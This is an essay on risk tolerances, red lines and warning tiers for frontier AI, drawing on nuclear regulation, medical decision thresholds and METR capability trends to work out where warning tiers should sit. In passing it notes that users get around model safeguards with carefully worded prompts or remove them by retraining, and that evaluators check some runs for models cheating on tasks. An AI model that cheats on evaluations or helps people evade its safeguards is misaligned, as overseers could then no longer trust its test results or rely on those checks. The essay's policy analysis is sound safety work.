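# Organisational risk tolerances and the use of several risk tiers below an intolerable threshold

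## What are risk tolerances, red lines and risk tiers?

An organisation's risk tolerance is the amount of a given risk that it has decided, in advance and in writing, to accept. Its red line, or intolerable threshold, is the level of risk at which the activity may not continue, whatever its benefits. Many organisations also divide the range of risk into risk tiers, which are bands between two thresholds, each with responses chosen in advance. Nuclear and aviation regulators have published limits of this kind since the 1980s. Developers of the most capable AI models began publishing their own in 2023, mostly defined by what a model can do, without specifying how much harm to expect from it.

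### The basic terms

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. For example, capsizing is a likely but mild harm for an imaginary rowing club upstream of a weir, because members capsize several times each summer and swim ashore. Once in several decades, a strong current might carry a boat over the weir and drown the crew, which is unlikely but very severe. A committee that only counted accidents would spend its effort on the capsizes.

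The committee writes down its risk tolerance. It accepts wet clothes and the odd damaged boat, but no more than a very small yearly chance of a drowning. Nobody can measure the chance of a drowning on a Saturday morning, so the club reads the water level from a gauge on the bridge. The water level is a risk indicator, a measurable quantity that stands in for the risk and shows which tier applies.

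Suppose the club guesses, from a few bad days, that crews begin to lose control of their boats when the water reaches about 2.5 metres. The committee sets its red line at 2.0 metres, and no boat goes out once the water reaches that level, even for a regatta. The half metre between this threshold and the level at which the club expects harm is the margin of safety. The committee leaves this margin because the 2.5 metre figure may be wrong.

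The club has a risk tier from 1.5 to 2.0 metres, in which only experienced crews may row, a safety launch goes with them, and someone reads the gauge every half-hour. This is also a warning tier, because it is meant to start a response before the water reaches the red line. If the river rises by 10 centimetres an hour, the warning time is the five hours it takes to get from 1.5 to 2.0 metres. The response time is how long the club needs to notice the rise, confirm it, decide what to do, and get every crew off the water. If the response time is six hours, the tier starts too late.

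Setting the limit in advance and in writing matters because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, companies have strong incentives to argue after the event that a risk was acceptable. A limit set beforehand removes that argument. They concede that the pressure then falls on the risk estimate. For example, a club captain who wants the regatta to go ahead cannot change the 2.0-metre limit, but he can read the gauge in his favour.

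### Appetite, tolerance and the NIST framework

"Risk limit", "tolerability limit" and "risk tolerance" can all mean the same thing. Koessler and colleagues note that "risk appetite" sometimes does too when the subject is business risk, meaning risk to the company itself, such as financial loss, lawsuits or a damaged reputation. Business risk is worth distinguishing from risk to the public. If the rowing club stakes its savings on a new boathouse, the members who choose the gamble also bear the loss, so "appetite" is a natural word for their willingness. When the possible harm falls on the public, the people who set the tolerance are not the ones who would suffer. Koessler and colleagues therefore regard regulators as the most legitimate body to set limits for risks to society, though they encourage companies to start experimenting with limits of their own.

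The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023. The framework has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), each with numbered subcategories, and subcategory Map 1.5 calls for organisations to determine and document their risk tolerances. NIST describes both the framework and its companion Playbook as voluntary. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. It does not prescribe a level because, according to NIST, the right level depends heavily on the use and the setting.

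*Map*, the chapter of NIST's Playbook on the Map function, suggests that organisations set several tolerance levels, allocate oversight resources to each, and identify a maximum above which they will not deploy a system or will retire it early. This outlines a red line with tiers below it, but gives no numbers. The organisation should record which regulations it followed, what criteria and assumptions it used, and how it arrived at the maximum. Decisions on whether to go ahead should be independent of anyone's financial or reputational stake in the outcome. If an organisation finds the risk too difficult to map, NIST allows that it may consider this a reason to stop.

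The framework is firmer about unacceptable risk. If severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, for instance, NIST recommends that the organisation safely stop developing and deploying the system until it can manage the risk. NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. These removals do not cover risk tolerance.

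Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have built on Map 1.5 for larger models. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) includes setting risk-tolerance thresholds among its high-priority steps, which it treats as a minimum for developers. A Berkeley profile for agents followed in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). Agents are AI systems that plan and take actions through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. According to a vendor's summary, Speeki's *Mapping your AI risk landscape*, the agent profile recommends several tiers below the intolerable threshold, so that an organisation has time to respond as a system approaches it.

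### Two lines with a band between them

The best-documented scheme of this kind comes from British nuclear regulation. Sir Frank Layfield, who reported on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that the government's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explain to the public what risks it tolerates. HSE responded with a first document in February 1988. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets out the general version of the scheme, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) sets out the current nuclear version.

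ONR regards an off-site person's yearly risk of death from accidents at the site as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. (Koessler and colleagues quote the same two figures "per plant-year", but ONR's own table gives them per year for an individual.) ONR uses "risk" to mean likelihood alone, so it accounts for severity by specifying the harm. For accidents that would kill 100 people or more, immediately or eventually, both thresholds are ten times lower, at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000,000 a year.

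Most British nuclear activity falls in the tolerable region, between the lines. In ONR's usage, tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of some benefit, keeping it under review, and reducing it further when possible. This is narrower than accepting a risk, which means taking it as it stands.

An operator inside the band therefore has continuing duties. HSE expects it to assess the risk properly, using the best available scientific evidence, and to review periodically whether new knowledge or techniques have made a further reduction possible. The central duty is to keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator starts from relevant good practice, the standards that the regulator recognises as satisfying the law, and then considers whether it could reasonably do more. It may decline a further measure only if it can show that the money, time or trouble required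 would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

No formula defines "grossly". For high risks, ONR starts from a factor of 10, which comes from evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry, and then judges case by case. As a rough example, suppose a new barrier would halve the yearly risk of death for each of 1,000 people, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 40,000, and would last 20 years. On average it would prevent half a death (1,000 × 0.000025 × 20 = 0.5). In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1,000,000, so the benefit is £500,000. With a factor of 10, the operator would struggle to justify refusing the barrier if it cost less than about £5 million.

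Above the upper line, ONR expects the operator to bring the risk down as quickly as possible, and it considers shutting the facility or curtailing the activity. The line is not a red line in the strict sense, because both British regulators allow a narrow exception for cases such as some stores of hazardous material, where there is no plant to shut down that would reduce the risk. Operation above the line may continue only if the operator demonstrates that no reasonably practicable option would reduce the risk further in the short term, and the regulator then wants a clear plan for the longer term. Most of the numbers are policy for inspectors and have no legal force, apart from certain dose limits in radiation law.

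Below the lower line, the regulator generally stops seeking improvements and only checks that the operator's claims are valid. The legal duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable still applies, as it does at every level of risk.

HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite". For workers, the limit is a 1 in 1,000 risk of death a year, while the actual death rate in British construction in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438. The limits rarely bite partly because public concern often determines whether a risk is unacceptable before the numerical limit does, and partly because they were meant for the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries do much better. In practice, then, the scheme is applied almost entirely to risks in the band below the upper limits.

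That band is a risk tier but only loosely a warning tier, because its main purpose is to reduce risk steadily, and a plant may stay in it for its whole working life. The guidance on dismantling old plants contains something closer to a warning tier. There, ONR expects operators to have test or surveillance criteria and to be able to act on them in time to prevent an unacceptable situation.

### Risk, capability and compute

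The rowing committee could monitor the rain in the hills, the water level at the bridge, and the chance of a drowning. Rain is easy to measure and gives the earliest warning, but much of it never reaches the river. The water level is a better guide. The committee's real concern is the chance of a drowning, which no instrument can measure. Thresholds for AI models have much the same structure. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is a rough proxy for the model's capabilities, which are an imperfect proxy for risk.

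| Threshold stated as | Example | Ease of measurement | Role that Koessler and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), in the EU AI Act | Easy, and possible to forecast early in development | A first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny |
| Model capability | The ability to give instructions for acquiring a biological weapon | Harder, through tests of the model | The main trigger for additional safeguards |
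| Risk | A maximum rise, in percentage points, in the likelihood that criminals use the model to cause a given amount of damage | Very unreliable at present | A basis for setting capability thresholds, and one input among several to decisions |

The United States also set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that the order was rescinded in January 2025.

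AI developers mostly use capability thresholds because they can test a model, whereas nobody can yet estimate reliably how much harm it will lead to. The harm also depends on matters outside the laboratory, such as how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies with thresholds of this type. (OpenAI's policy of 2023 used the name "risk thresholds" for them, which Koessler and colleagues regard as a misnomer, since they contain neither a likelihood nor a severity.)

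Capability thresholds have several weaknesses. Koessler and colleagues found that companies had mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and had paid less attention to how likely that harm was. A threshold set this way may be too strict, for example if malicious actors have no access to the model. Thresholds for different capabilities, such as hacking and persuasion, may also unintentionally correspond to quite different levels of risk. Raman and colleagues object that a narrow focus on advanced capabilities leaves out harms such as large-scale discrimination, which can accumulate as organisations adopt AI systems in critical areas.

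As a remedy, Koessler and colleagues propose working backwards. A company first states how much risk is too much. It then models how a capability could lead to harm, finds the level at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and sets its capability threshold there. The rowing club did this when it turned a very small chance of a drowning into a limit of 2.0 metres on a gauge. Because the estimates are so poor, Koessler and colleagues want the risk figure to inform the capability threshold but not determine it. This seems right for now, although it leaves a good deal to the company's judgement.

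International commitments also leave the choice open. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model or system, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". According to Raman and colleagues, the companies may define these thresholds through capabilities, risk estimates, the safeguards in place, the deployment context or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. At the same summit, 27 nations and the European Union announced that they also intended to define such thresholds.

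Because of the phrase "unless adequately mitigated", a model can pass a capability threshold in a developer's policy without crossing the red line. The company has ruled out the dangerous capability without matching safeguards, so it may proceed once its safeguards are adequate. The capability threshold alone is therefore closer to the lower edge of a tier, and the extra safeguards are the response the company has fixed in advance.

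## Why set several tiers instead of one cutoff?

Koessler and colleagues point out that a single threshold already creates two tiers. The activity goes ahead if the risk is below the threshold and stops if it is above, until someone reduces the risk. A second threshold adds a middle tier, which gives the organisation responses short of stopping. In that tier the activity may continue on conditions, such as gathering particular information or notifying the board or a regulator.

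In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) sketch four risk tiers for AI: acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. Their memo came out of an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. One tier can include quite different harms. In their illustration, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might both be unacceptable. A single cutoff provides no suitable response to cases between those figures.

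### Slow responses and poor estimates

Most safeguards take time to put in place. Caputo and colleagues therefore want a developer to forecast a model's capabilities before training begins, based on the planned compute, data and architecture, and use this forecast to assign a preliminary tier. Some measures then start at once. Security against theft, for example, has to cover the whole of training, because anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run the model. For later measures, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, the developer only has to plan and prepare at this stage. It tests the model at intervals during training and adds precautions if the model is more capable than forecast. A developer that relied on one cutoff and one test at the end would find out too late to protect the weights. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts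 are less reliable for models specialised in fields such as biology, and for models that gain ability by reasoning for longer before they answer.

How early the first response should start depends partly on the kind of defence needed. Raman and colleagues suggest drawing a firm line earlier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than for cyberattacks, because new physical defences are often harder, more expensive and slower to produce than software patches.

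Uncertain estimates are another reason for a middle tier. Suppose a developer will not accept a model that raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task by 20 percentage points. A trial puts the rise at 12 points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 22. The model passes under a single cutoff because 12 is less than 20, even though the interval extends above the limit. Raman and colleagues say that an interval overlapping the intolerable threshold should trigger more work with a larger sample. Koessler and colleagues likewise suggest that crossing a threshold could require an extra set of in-depth tests, perhaps with outside evaluators. Under both proposals, the organisation responds to uncertainty by seeking a better estimate, which a rule with only "go" and "stop" does not provide for.

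An increase in a dangerous capability can be statistically significant and still small. Raman and colleagues do not want developers to treat every detectable increase as intolerable, partly because this would discourage developers from looking for increases. They recommend that developers respond to small increases by searching more broadly or deeply for hazards, and by investing in safeguards before the increases become substantial.

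The NRC, the US federal nuclear regulator, has followed similar reasoning since about 1980. It defined four classes of emergency, the lowest two for minor events, because a minor event could become serious if an operator made a mistake or equipment failed, or could be an early sign of a serious condition that had not yet fully developed. According to Arizona's media kit, *Emergency Classification Levels* (2022), the lowest class means that the plant has had a minor problem, officials have been notified, and the public does not need to do anything. A false alarm at that level therefore causes very little disruption.

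### When a cheap response pays

The more harmful or disruptive a response is, the more evidence it needs. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* illustrates this with two diseases. Malaria can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when the patient probably has something else. Chemotherapy is so toxic that a doctor who finds a suspicious lung lesion wants to be almost certain it is cancer before starting treatment. Each treatment has a therapeutic threshold, the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good.

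*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer's 1980 finding that the single threshold splits in two when a doctor can also order a test, even an imperfect one. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes the same three options for general practitioners, whose scoring rules for conditions such as deep vein thrombosis increasingly rely on them.

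For an organisation, preparing to stop can serve as the test. Suppose the river reaches 1.5 metres, the start of the warning tier, during the rowing club's regatta. In the club's records, the river went on to reach the red line in 30% of such cases, so p = 0.3. The club can prepare by moving the course close to the landing stage and putting marshals on standby, which costs k = 1. Stopping the regatta costs S = 20. If the river reaches the red line while the club is unprepared, the crews are too far away to get off the water in time, and the expected loss is L = 100, including the chance of a drowning.

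The club can choose among three policies. If it acts only at the red line, its expected cost is pL = 0.3 × 100 = 30. If it stops the regatta at the first sign, it always pays S = 20. If it prepares at 1.5 metres and stops the regatta only if the river keeps rising, its expected cost is k + pS = 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.

Preparing is cheaper than stopping at the first sign when k + pS < S, or k < (1 − p)S. The right-hand side is the expected cost of calling off regattas unnecessarily, here 0.7 × 20 = 14. Preparing is cheaper than waiting when k + pS < pL, or k < p(L − S). Here the right-hand side is the expected loss the club avoids by being ready when the river reaches the line, 0.3 × 80 = 24. The tier is worthwhile only if k is below both figures, so the club should be willing to spend up to 14 on preparation.

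The answer changes with the probability that a warning is genuine:

| Policy | Expected cost | p = 0.01 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act only at the red line | pL | 1 | 30 | 97 |
| Stop at the first sign | S | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Prepare, then stop only if needed | k + pS | 1.2 | 7 | 20.4 |

With these costs, preparing is best when p is between 0.0125 and 0.95. Below that range, nearly all warnings are false alarms, and even a cheap response is wasted. A club that started its tier at 0.8 metres might be in this position. Above the range, the river is almost sure to reach the red line, and the club may as well stop at once. If the club could not prepare at all, it would have a single cutoff at p = S/L = 0.2, where waiting and stopping cost the same. Preparation is worth most at that point (up to 16), because the choice between only "go" and "stop" is hardest there.

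These figures assume that a club that has prepared always gets its crews off the water in time. Suppose instead that it does so with probability q, and loses the full 100 if it fails. The expected loss from preparing is then 1 + 0.3 × (20q + 100(1 − q)), or 31 − 24q. This is less than the loss of 20 from stopping at the first sign only if q is above about 46%, so a club whose standby arrangements work one time in three would do better to cancel at the first sign.

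The assumption is much harder to meet when the loss is very large. If L is 10,000 and nothing else changes, preparing beats an early stop only if the later stop succeeds at least 99.6% of the time. The calculation therefore supports a middle tier for ordinary losses but an early stop for catastrophic ones, unless the organisation has very good evidence that it can stop later.

A tier must also be able to change what the organisation does. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* makes this point about a test for tuberculosis. If a patient is already very likely to have the disease, a negative result may leave the probability above the treatment threshold, in which case the doctor will treat anyway and there is no reason to test. Similarly, a committee has no reason to read the gauge every half-hour if it would hold its regatta whatever the reading.

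### Commitments made early

The argument for fixing limits in advance applies to a single cutoff too, but with several tiers it also applies to the responses. Caputo and colleagues write that tiers force risk managers to define beforehand which levels are serious or unacceptable and to commit to a response at each. They add that published tiers show the public how much risk it is being asked to bear and what the developer is doing about it.

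Several tiers may also ease the pressure that limits set in advance put on the people estimating the risk. With a single cutoff, that pressure is greatest because one estimate decides whether a product goes ahead. An estimate that only triggers a report to the board has smaller consequences. If the risk later approaches the intolerable threshold, the earlier estimates are already on record, which makes a sudden favourable one harder to defend. This is a guess about incentives, and managers who see the first tier as a step towards a halt may press for a favourable estimate there too.

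The estimates therefore still need checks, even with several tiers. Koessler and colleagues suggest using more assessors, including outsiders, and dividing the question between them. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with the initial idea, and others how much it helps with acquiring, multiplying, formulating and releasing the agent. This would make it harder for any one assessor to steer the overall estimate.

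### How a tier differs from a margin of safety

A tier and a margin of safety both make an organisation act before harm is expected, but a margin does this by moving the cutoff. If the rowing club lowered its red line from 2.0 to 1.8 metres, it would have a wider margin below the 2.5 metres at which it expects crews to lose control. It would also lose every day's rowing between 1.8 and 2.0 metres, including days when the river was about to fall. The club's response at 1.7 metres would be the same as before.

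Adding a tier below the cutoff leaves the cutoff unchanged and gives the organisation something to monitor and an action to take before reaching it. For example, a rowing club can keep rowing with a safety launch on the water while it takes half-hourly readings to learn whether the river is still rising.

The tier and the margin protect against different mistakes. If crews actually begin to lose control at 1.9 metres, the tier is little help, because the club will follow its rules and still let boats out in dangerous water. Only a wider margin covers that error. But the margin does not get anyone off the water if the river rises while nobody is watching. An organisation usually needs both, because money spent on one does not make up for the lack of the other.

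Caputo and colleagues add a safety buffer to each tier boundary, so that measurement error does not put a borderline system in too low a tier. The buffer can be smaller where measurements are more accurate. It should be larger at higher tiers, where misclassification does more harm, and a developer should need stronger evidence to shrink it there. The rowing club might need only a small buffer at 1.5 metres, where its tier starts, and treat a reading of 1.45 as 1.5, because a gauge that read too low there would only delay the safety launch. At the 2.0-metre red line, the same error could leave crews out in dangerous water, so the club might treat 1.85 as 2.0.

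Raman and colleagues also recommend both a margin and a warning tier, although they do not separate them in these terms. They advise setting an intolerable-risk threshold at roughly the point where the increase in risk is "substantial", which leaves a margin before it becomes "severe". For self-replication, they want the threshold several levels before the red line, which is a model's ability to copy itself. Their reason is that, without reliable risk estimates, they prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds that err towards safety. They also recommend using small increases in capability as triggers for further investigation, which is closer to a warning tier because it adds a response without moving the threshold.

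Raman and colleagues blur the distinction when they apply it. They say that not every threshold they recommend calls for an immediate halt, and that some may only trigger stronger risk management. A threshold that only triggers stronger risk management is the start of a warning tier, even if it is labelled "intolerable". Organisations that adopt the recommendations would do well to state which thresholds require a halt, because staff who see work continue past one "intolerable" threshold may expect it to continue past the next.

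### The case for one bright line

The best-known argument for a single line comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, in a passage on limits in war reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*. Neither side used gas in the Second World War, and Schelling observed that "no gas" is a simple and unambiguous rule, while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances. The two sides might have permitted gas only against soldiers, only in defence, only in shells, or only after a warning. Enemies can settle on a complete ban without negotiating, but they have no obvious way to settle on the same partial rule, and each can suspect the other of cheating.

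This advantage is greatest between parties who distrust each other. The *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) workshop paper notes that the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines all rest on the claim that some risks must be prohibited, not just managed. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* similarly proposes red lines as a way for countries to coordinate. It came out of the 2024 Beijing session of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

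A single cutoff is also easier to verify. Raman and colleagues want thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. That is difficult for one threshold, and a scheme with four tiers has three to specify. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that organisations have taken different and sometimes incompatible approaches to tiers, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare developers or work out the total risk.

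The third advantage of a single cutoff is that it is hard to bargain over. A middle tier allows an activity under certain conditions, and people will argue about those conditions. Koessler and colleagues report that critics have called the ALARP duty, which governs the middle band in British nuclear regulation, vague, overcautious and bad for innovation. A tier may also depend on a baseline that can shift. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that many AI organisations now judge a model by its marginal risk, the difference it makes relative to some baseline, and that they choose different baselines. Raman and colleagues warn that if the baseline is whatever models are already available, each release can look like a small step while the total risk keeps growing. A tier defined by marginal risk could allow that growth without anyone breaking a rule.

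A middle tier is only as reliable as the safeguards it depends on. In early 2025, Raman and colleagues judged virtually all safeguards on model capabilities to be unreliable, because users could get around them with carefully worded prompts or remove them by further training. Caputo and colleagues write that as long as attackers can remove the safeguards, an extremely capable system may belong in the unacceptable tier whatever its developer does.

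These are good arguments for a bright line at the top of the scheme but weaker ones against tiers below it, because an organisation does not have to negotiate its own early responses with an adversary. At its next meeting, in Venice, IDAIS itself kept the red lines agreed in Beijing and also called for early-warning thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model may cross a red line or come close to crossing one. Under the statement, which Gardels reprints in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, models below these thresholds need only limited testing. For models above them, states could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case before further training or deployment.

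A single cutoff is better than several tiers when there is nothing useful to observe before reaching it. Firing a first nuclear weapon, for example, is a single irreversible act, with no intermediate stage that the other side could observe and use to prepare. In the regatta example's terms, q is zero. Preparation costs 1 and the loss still follows, so the middle policy costs 31, compared with 30 for doing nothing. The only worthwhile choice is whether to permit the act. An intermediate tier is also not worth running if stopping costs little enough. If calling off the regatta cost less than putting the marshals on standby, the club should call it off.

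Caputo and colleagues expect minor harms from cyberattacks to appear before major ones, because attackers with better AI will break into weak systems before hardened ones. They also expect existing reporting systems to pick up many of these attacks, so each reported incident gives evidence of the current level of risk. Where numerical estimates are impossible, they suggest defining the top tier as a full harmful scenario and the lower tiers as partial versions of it. This works only for scenarios that unfold in stages.

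A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can use both a single cutoff and earlier warning tiers. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but as Raman and colleagues point out, it cannot effectively recall weights once it has released them. They therefore suggest a threshold for open release well below human expertise, perhaps halfway to it, which leaves a wide margin for error in an irreversible decision. The capabilities that would make the release dangerous usually have measurable precursors, so the developer can still set warning tiers for them during training.

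## How far below the red line should a warning tier sit?

A warning tier must sit far enough below the red line for the organisation to finish its response before the risk reaches that line. The gap this requires depends on how fast the risk indicator rises, whether it jumps, and how accurately it can be measured.

### Response time

For an organisation that relies on periodic tests, the response time, R, is the longest gap between tests plus the time it needs to evaluate the results, decide what to do and install safeguards. The whole gap counts because the indicator might enter the tier just after a test and go unnoticed until the next one.

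Suppose a developer tests its models for a dangerous capability every two months. It needs one month to evaluate the results, one month to decide and four months to install safeguards, so R = 2 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 8 months. The developer also has to allow for any harm that would continue after a stop, or that an agent could do while staff were stopping it.

A month is a reasonable allowance for evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models on software tasks, typically needs at least one to two weeks per evaluation, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but equipment fails, some tasks need repair, and several people check suspicious runs for cheating. METR also skips some models because its capacity is limited. When it updated its results in May 2026, it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or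 GPT-5.5. A developer that relied on one outside evaluator could therefore wait much longer between tests than it had planned.

### Steady growth

If the indicator rises at a steady rate, the gap between the tier and the red line must be at least that rate multiplied by R. The rowing club takes six hours to respond and the river rises by 10 centimetres an hour, so the gap must be at least 60 centimetres, and the tier should start at 1.4 metres instead of 1.5.

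Chemical plants and refineries place their alarms in much the same way. Two documents describe the usual practice: ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of companies that use industrial equipment. Both define an alarm as a signal that requires the operator to act. For each alarm, engineers record what could go wrong, what the operator should do and how much time the operator has to do it. They then set the alarm by working backwards from the point at which the damage would occur.

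Suppose a tank overflows at 10 metres and is filling at 2 centimetres a minute. The operator needs 10 minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and close a valve, and the flow takes another 5 minutes to stop. The liquid can rise 30 centimetres in those 15 minutes. If the gauge may read up to 10 centimetres low, the alarm should sound at a reading of 9.6 metres.

American nuclear regulation has a formal version of this calculation. Under 10 CFR 50.36, the federal rule on reactors' technical specifications, a reactor has safety limits on important variables, and the operator must shut it down if it exceeds one. The operator must also set the automatic protection to correct the problem before the variable reaches the limit. Engineers first work out the latest point at which the protection can start and still succeed, given delays in the sensors and machinery. They then move the actual setting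 further from the limit to cover instrument error, including expected drift between calibrations.

Engineers usually combine independent random errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If a sensor may be out by 3 units and its electronics by 4, the allowance is √(3² + 4²) = 5 units. This is less than the plain sum of 7 because the two errors are unlikely to be at their worst in the same direction at once. Engineers add errors in full when they always push the reading the same way. Many errors in AI tests are of this kind. For instance, a tester who fails to find the best way to prompt a model will understate what it can do, and more tests by the same method will not correct this.

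### Growth by doubling

Many measures of AI capability grow by a roughly constant percentage each month, so the amount they gain keeps increasing. A quantity like this has a doubling time, d, in which it grows to twice its value. If it starts at the tier threshold T, then after t months it has reached T × 2^(t/d). It reaches the red line L when 2^(t/d) = L/T. The warning time is therefore:

W = d × log2(L/T)

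This is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the tier and the red line. W must be at least R, which gives the rule for placing the tier:

L/T ≥ 2^(R/d)

With R = 8 months and d = 4 months, the indicator can double twice during the response, reaching four times its starting value. The tier can therefore start no higher than 25% of the red line. The table gives the highest starting point for other values.

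| Doubling time | R = 4 months | R = 8 months | R = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 67% | 45% | 30% |
| 4 months | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 89 days | 39% | 15% | 6% |

These starting points are lower than most people would guess. A tier halfway to the red line gives only one doubling time of warning, however high or low the red line is. If a capability doubled every four months, the halfway threshold that Raman and colleagues suggest for open release would give four months' notice, half of what the hypothetical developer needs.

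The developer can raise the tier if it shortens its response. Installing the safeguards in advance would remove the four-month step, which would cut R to four months and could let the tier start at 50%. Monthly tests would help much less, cutting R only to seven months and raising the tier to 30%.

The rule for steady growth applies again to measures on which each doubling adds the same number of points. One such measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests. Naam's rule of thumb, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that five points on this index correspond to one doubling in the length of task a model can complete. A tier two doublings below the red line would then be ten points below it.

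A success rate needs different treatment because it cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March 2026 and 46% in October. The rate doubled in those seven months but can double only once more. One option is to apply the rule to the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds rose from 0.30 to 0.85, doubling about every 4.6 months. For a hypothetical red line at 80% success, where the odds are 4, a response time of eight months would put the tier at odds of about 1.2, or a success rate of 55%. This assumes that the odds keep growing at the same pace, which two readings are not enough to establish.

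### How fast AI capabilities grow

The doubling times in the table come from METR's work on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less time.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks and recalculated the trend. The doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. It is 196 days since 2019 (which METR rounds to seven months), 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table's four-month row is close to the 131-day estimate.

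METR's 95% confidence interval for that estimate is 107 to 161 days, so with an eight-month response the tier could belong anywhere from 21% to 35% of the red line. The choice of starting date for the trend matters even more, and a developer cannot make it on statistics alone. A developer that uses the trend since 2019 will put its tier three times as high as one that uses the trend since 2024. The faster rate seems the better choice for a severe risk, because wasting some effort on a tier that starts too early is better than risking one that starts too late to give any protection.

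The growth rate can also change after an organisation has set its tiers. METR examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If an indicator that doubles every four months began growing twice as fast, a tier at 25% of the red line would give four months of warning instead of eight. To restore the eight months, the developer would have to move the tier to about 6%.

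METR warned that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, and that the index behind the estimate may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have little means of checking the result. But even the low end of the range would cut the eight months to about six, so a developer should recalculate its tiers whenever its growth estimate changes.

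### What task length leaves out

Task length is a proxy for capability and does not measure risk. Doubling the length of the tasks a model can complete does not double its chance of causing a disaster. The risk may barely change over several doublings and then rise steeply once a model can carry out every step of an attack. A tier at 25% of a red line stated in hours therefore marks when to start work, and reaching it does not mean that the risk is a quarter of the intolerable level.

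METR's time horizon is a narrow measure even of capability. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other fields to differ greatly. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too unrealistic to be much evidence of AI's wider effects. He quotes METR's own list of ways they differ from real work. For example, a computer scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks penalise mistakes.

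Data from inside AI companies support part of this criticism. According to Naam, AI models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure.

A constant discrepancy of this size would not affect where a tier should sit. If real tasks were always 33 times shorter than METR's figures, a developer could divide both the tier and the red line by 33 without changing the ratio between them. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models can handle rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If he is right, a tier based on METR's trend would give more warning than the formula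 predicts, but the developer would start work earlier than necessary.

Conversely, an average can hide an ability that has almost reached the red line. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. With the imaginary red line at 80% and the tier at 55%, an overall success rate of 46% would be below the tier even though the rate for monitoring tasks was just under the red line. A developer concerned about one ability needs to test it separately.

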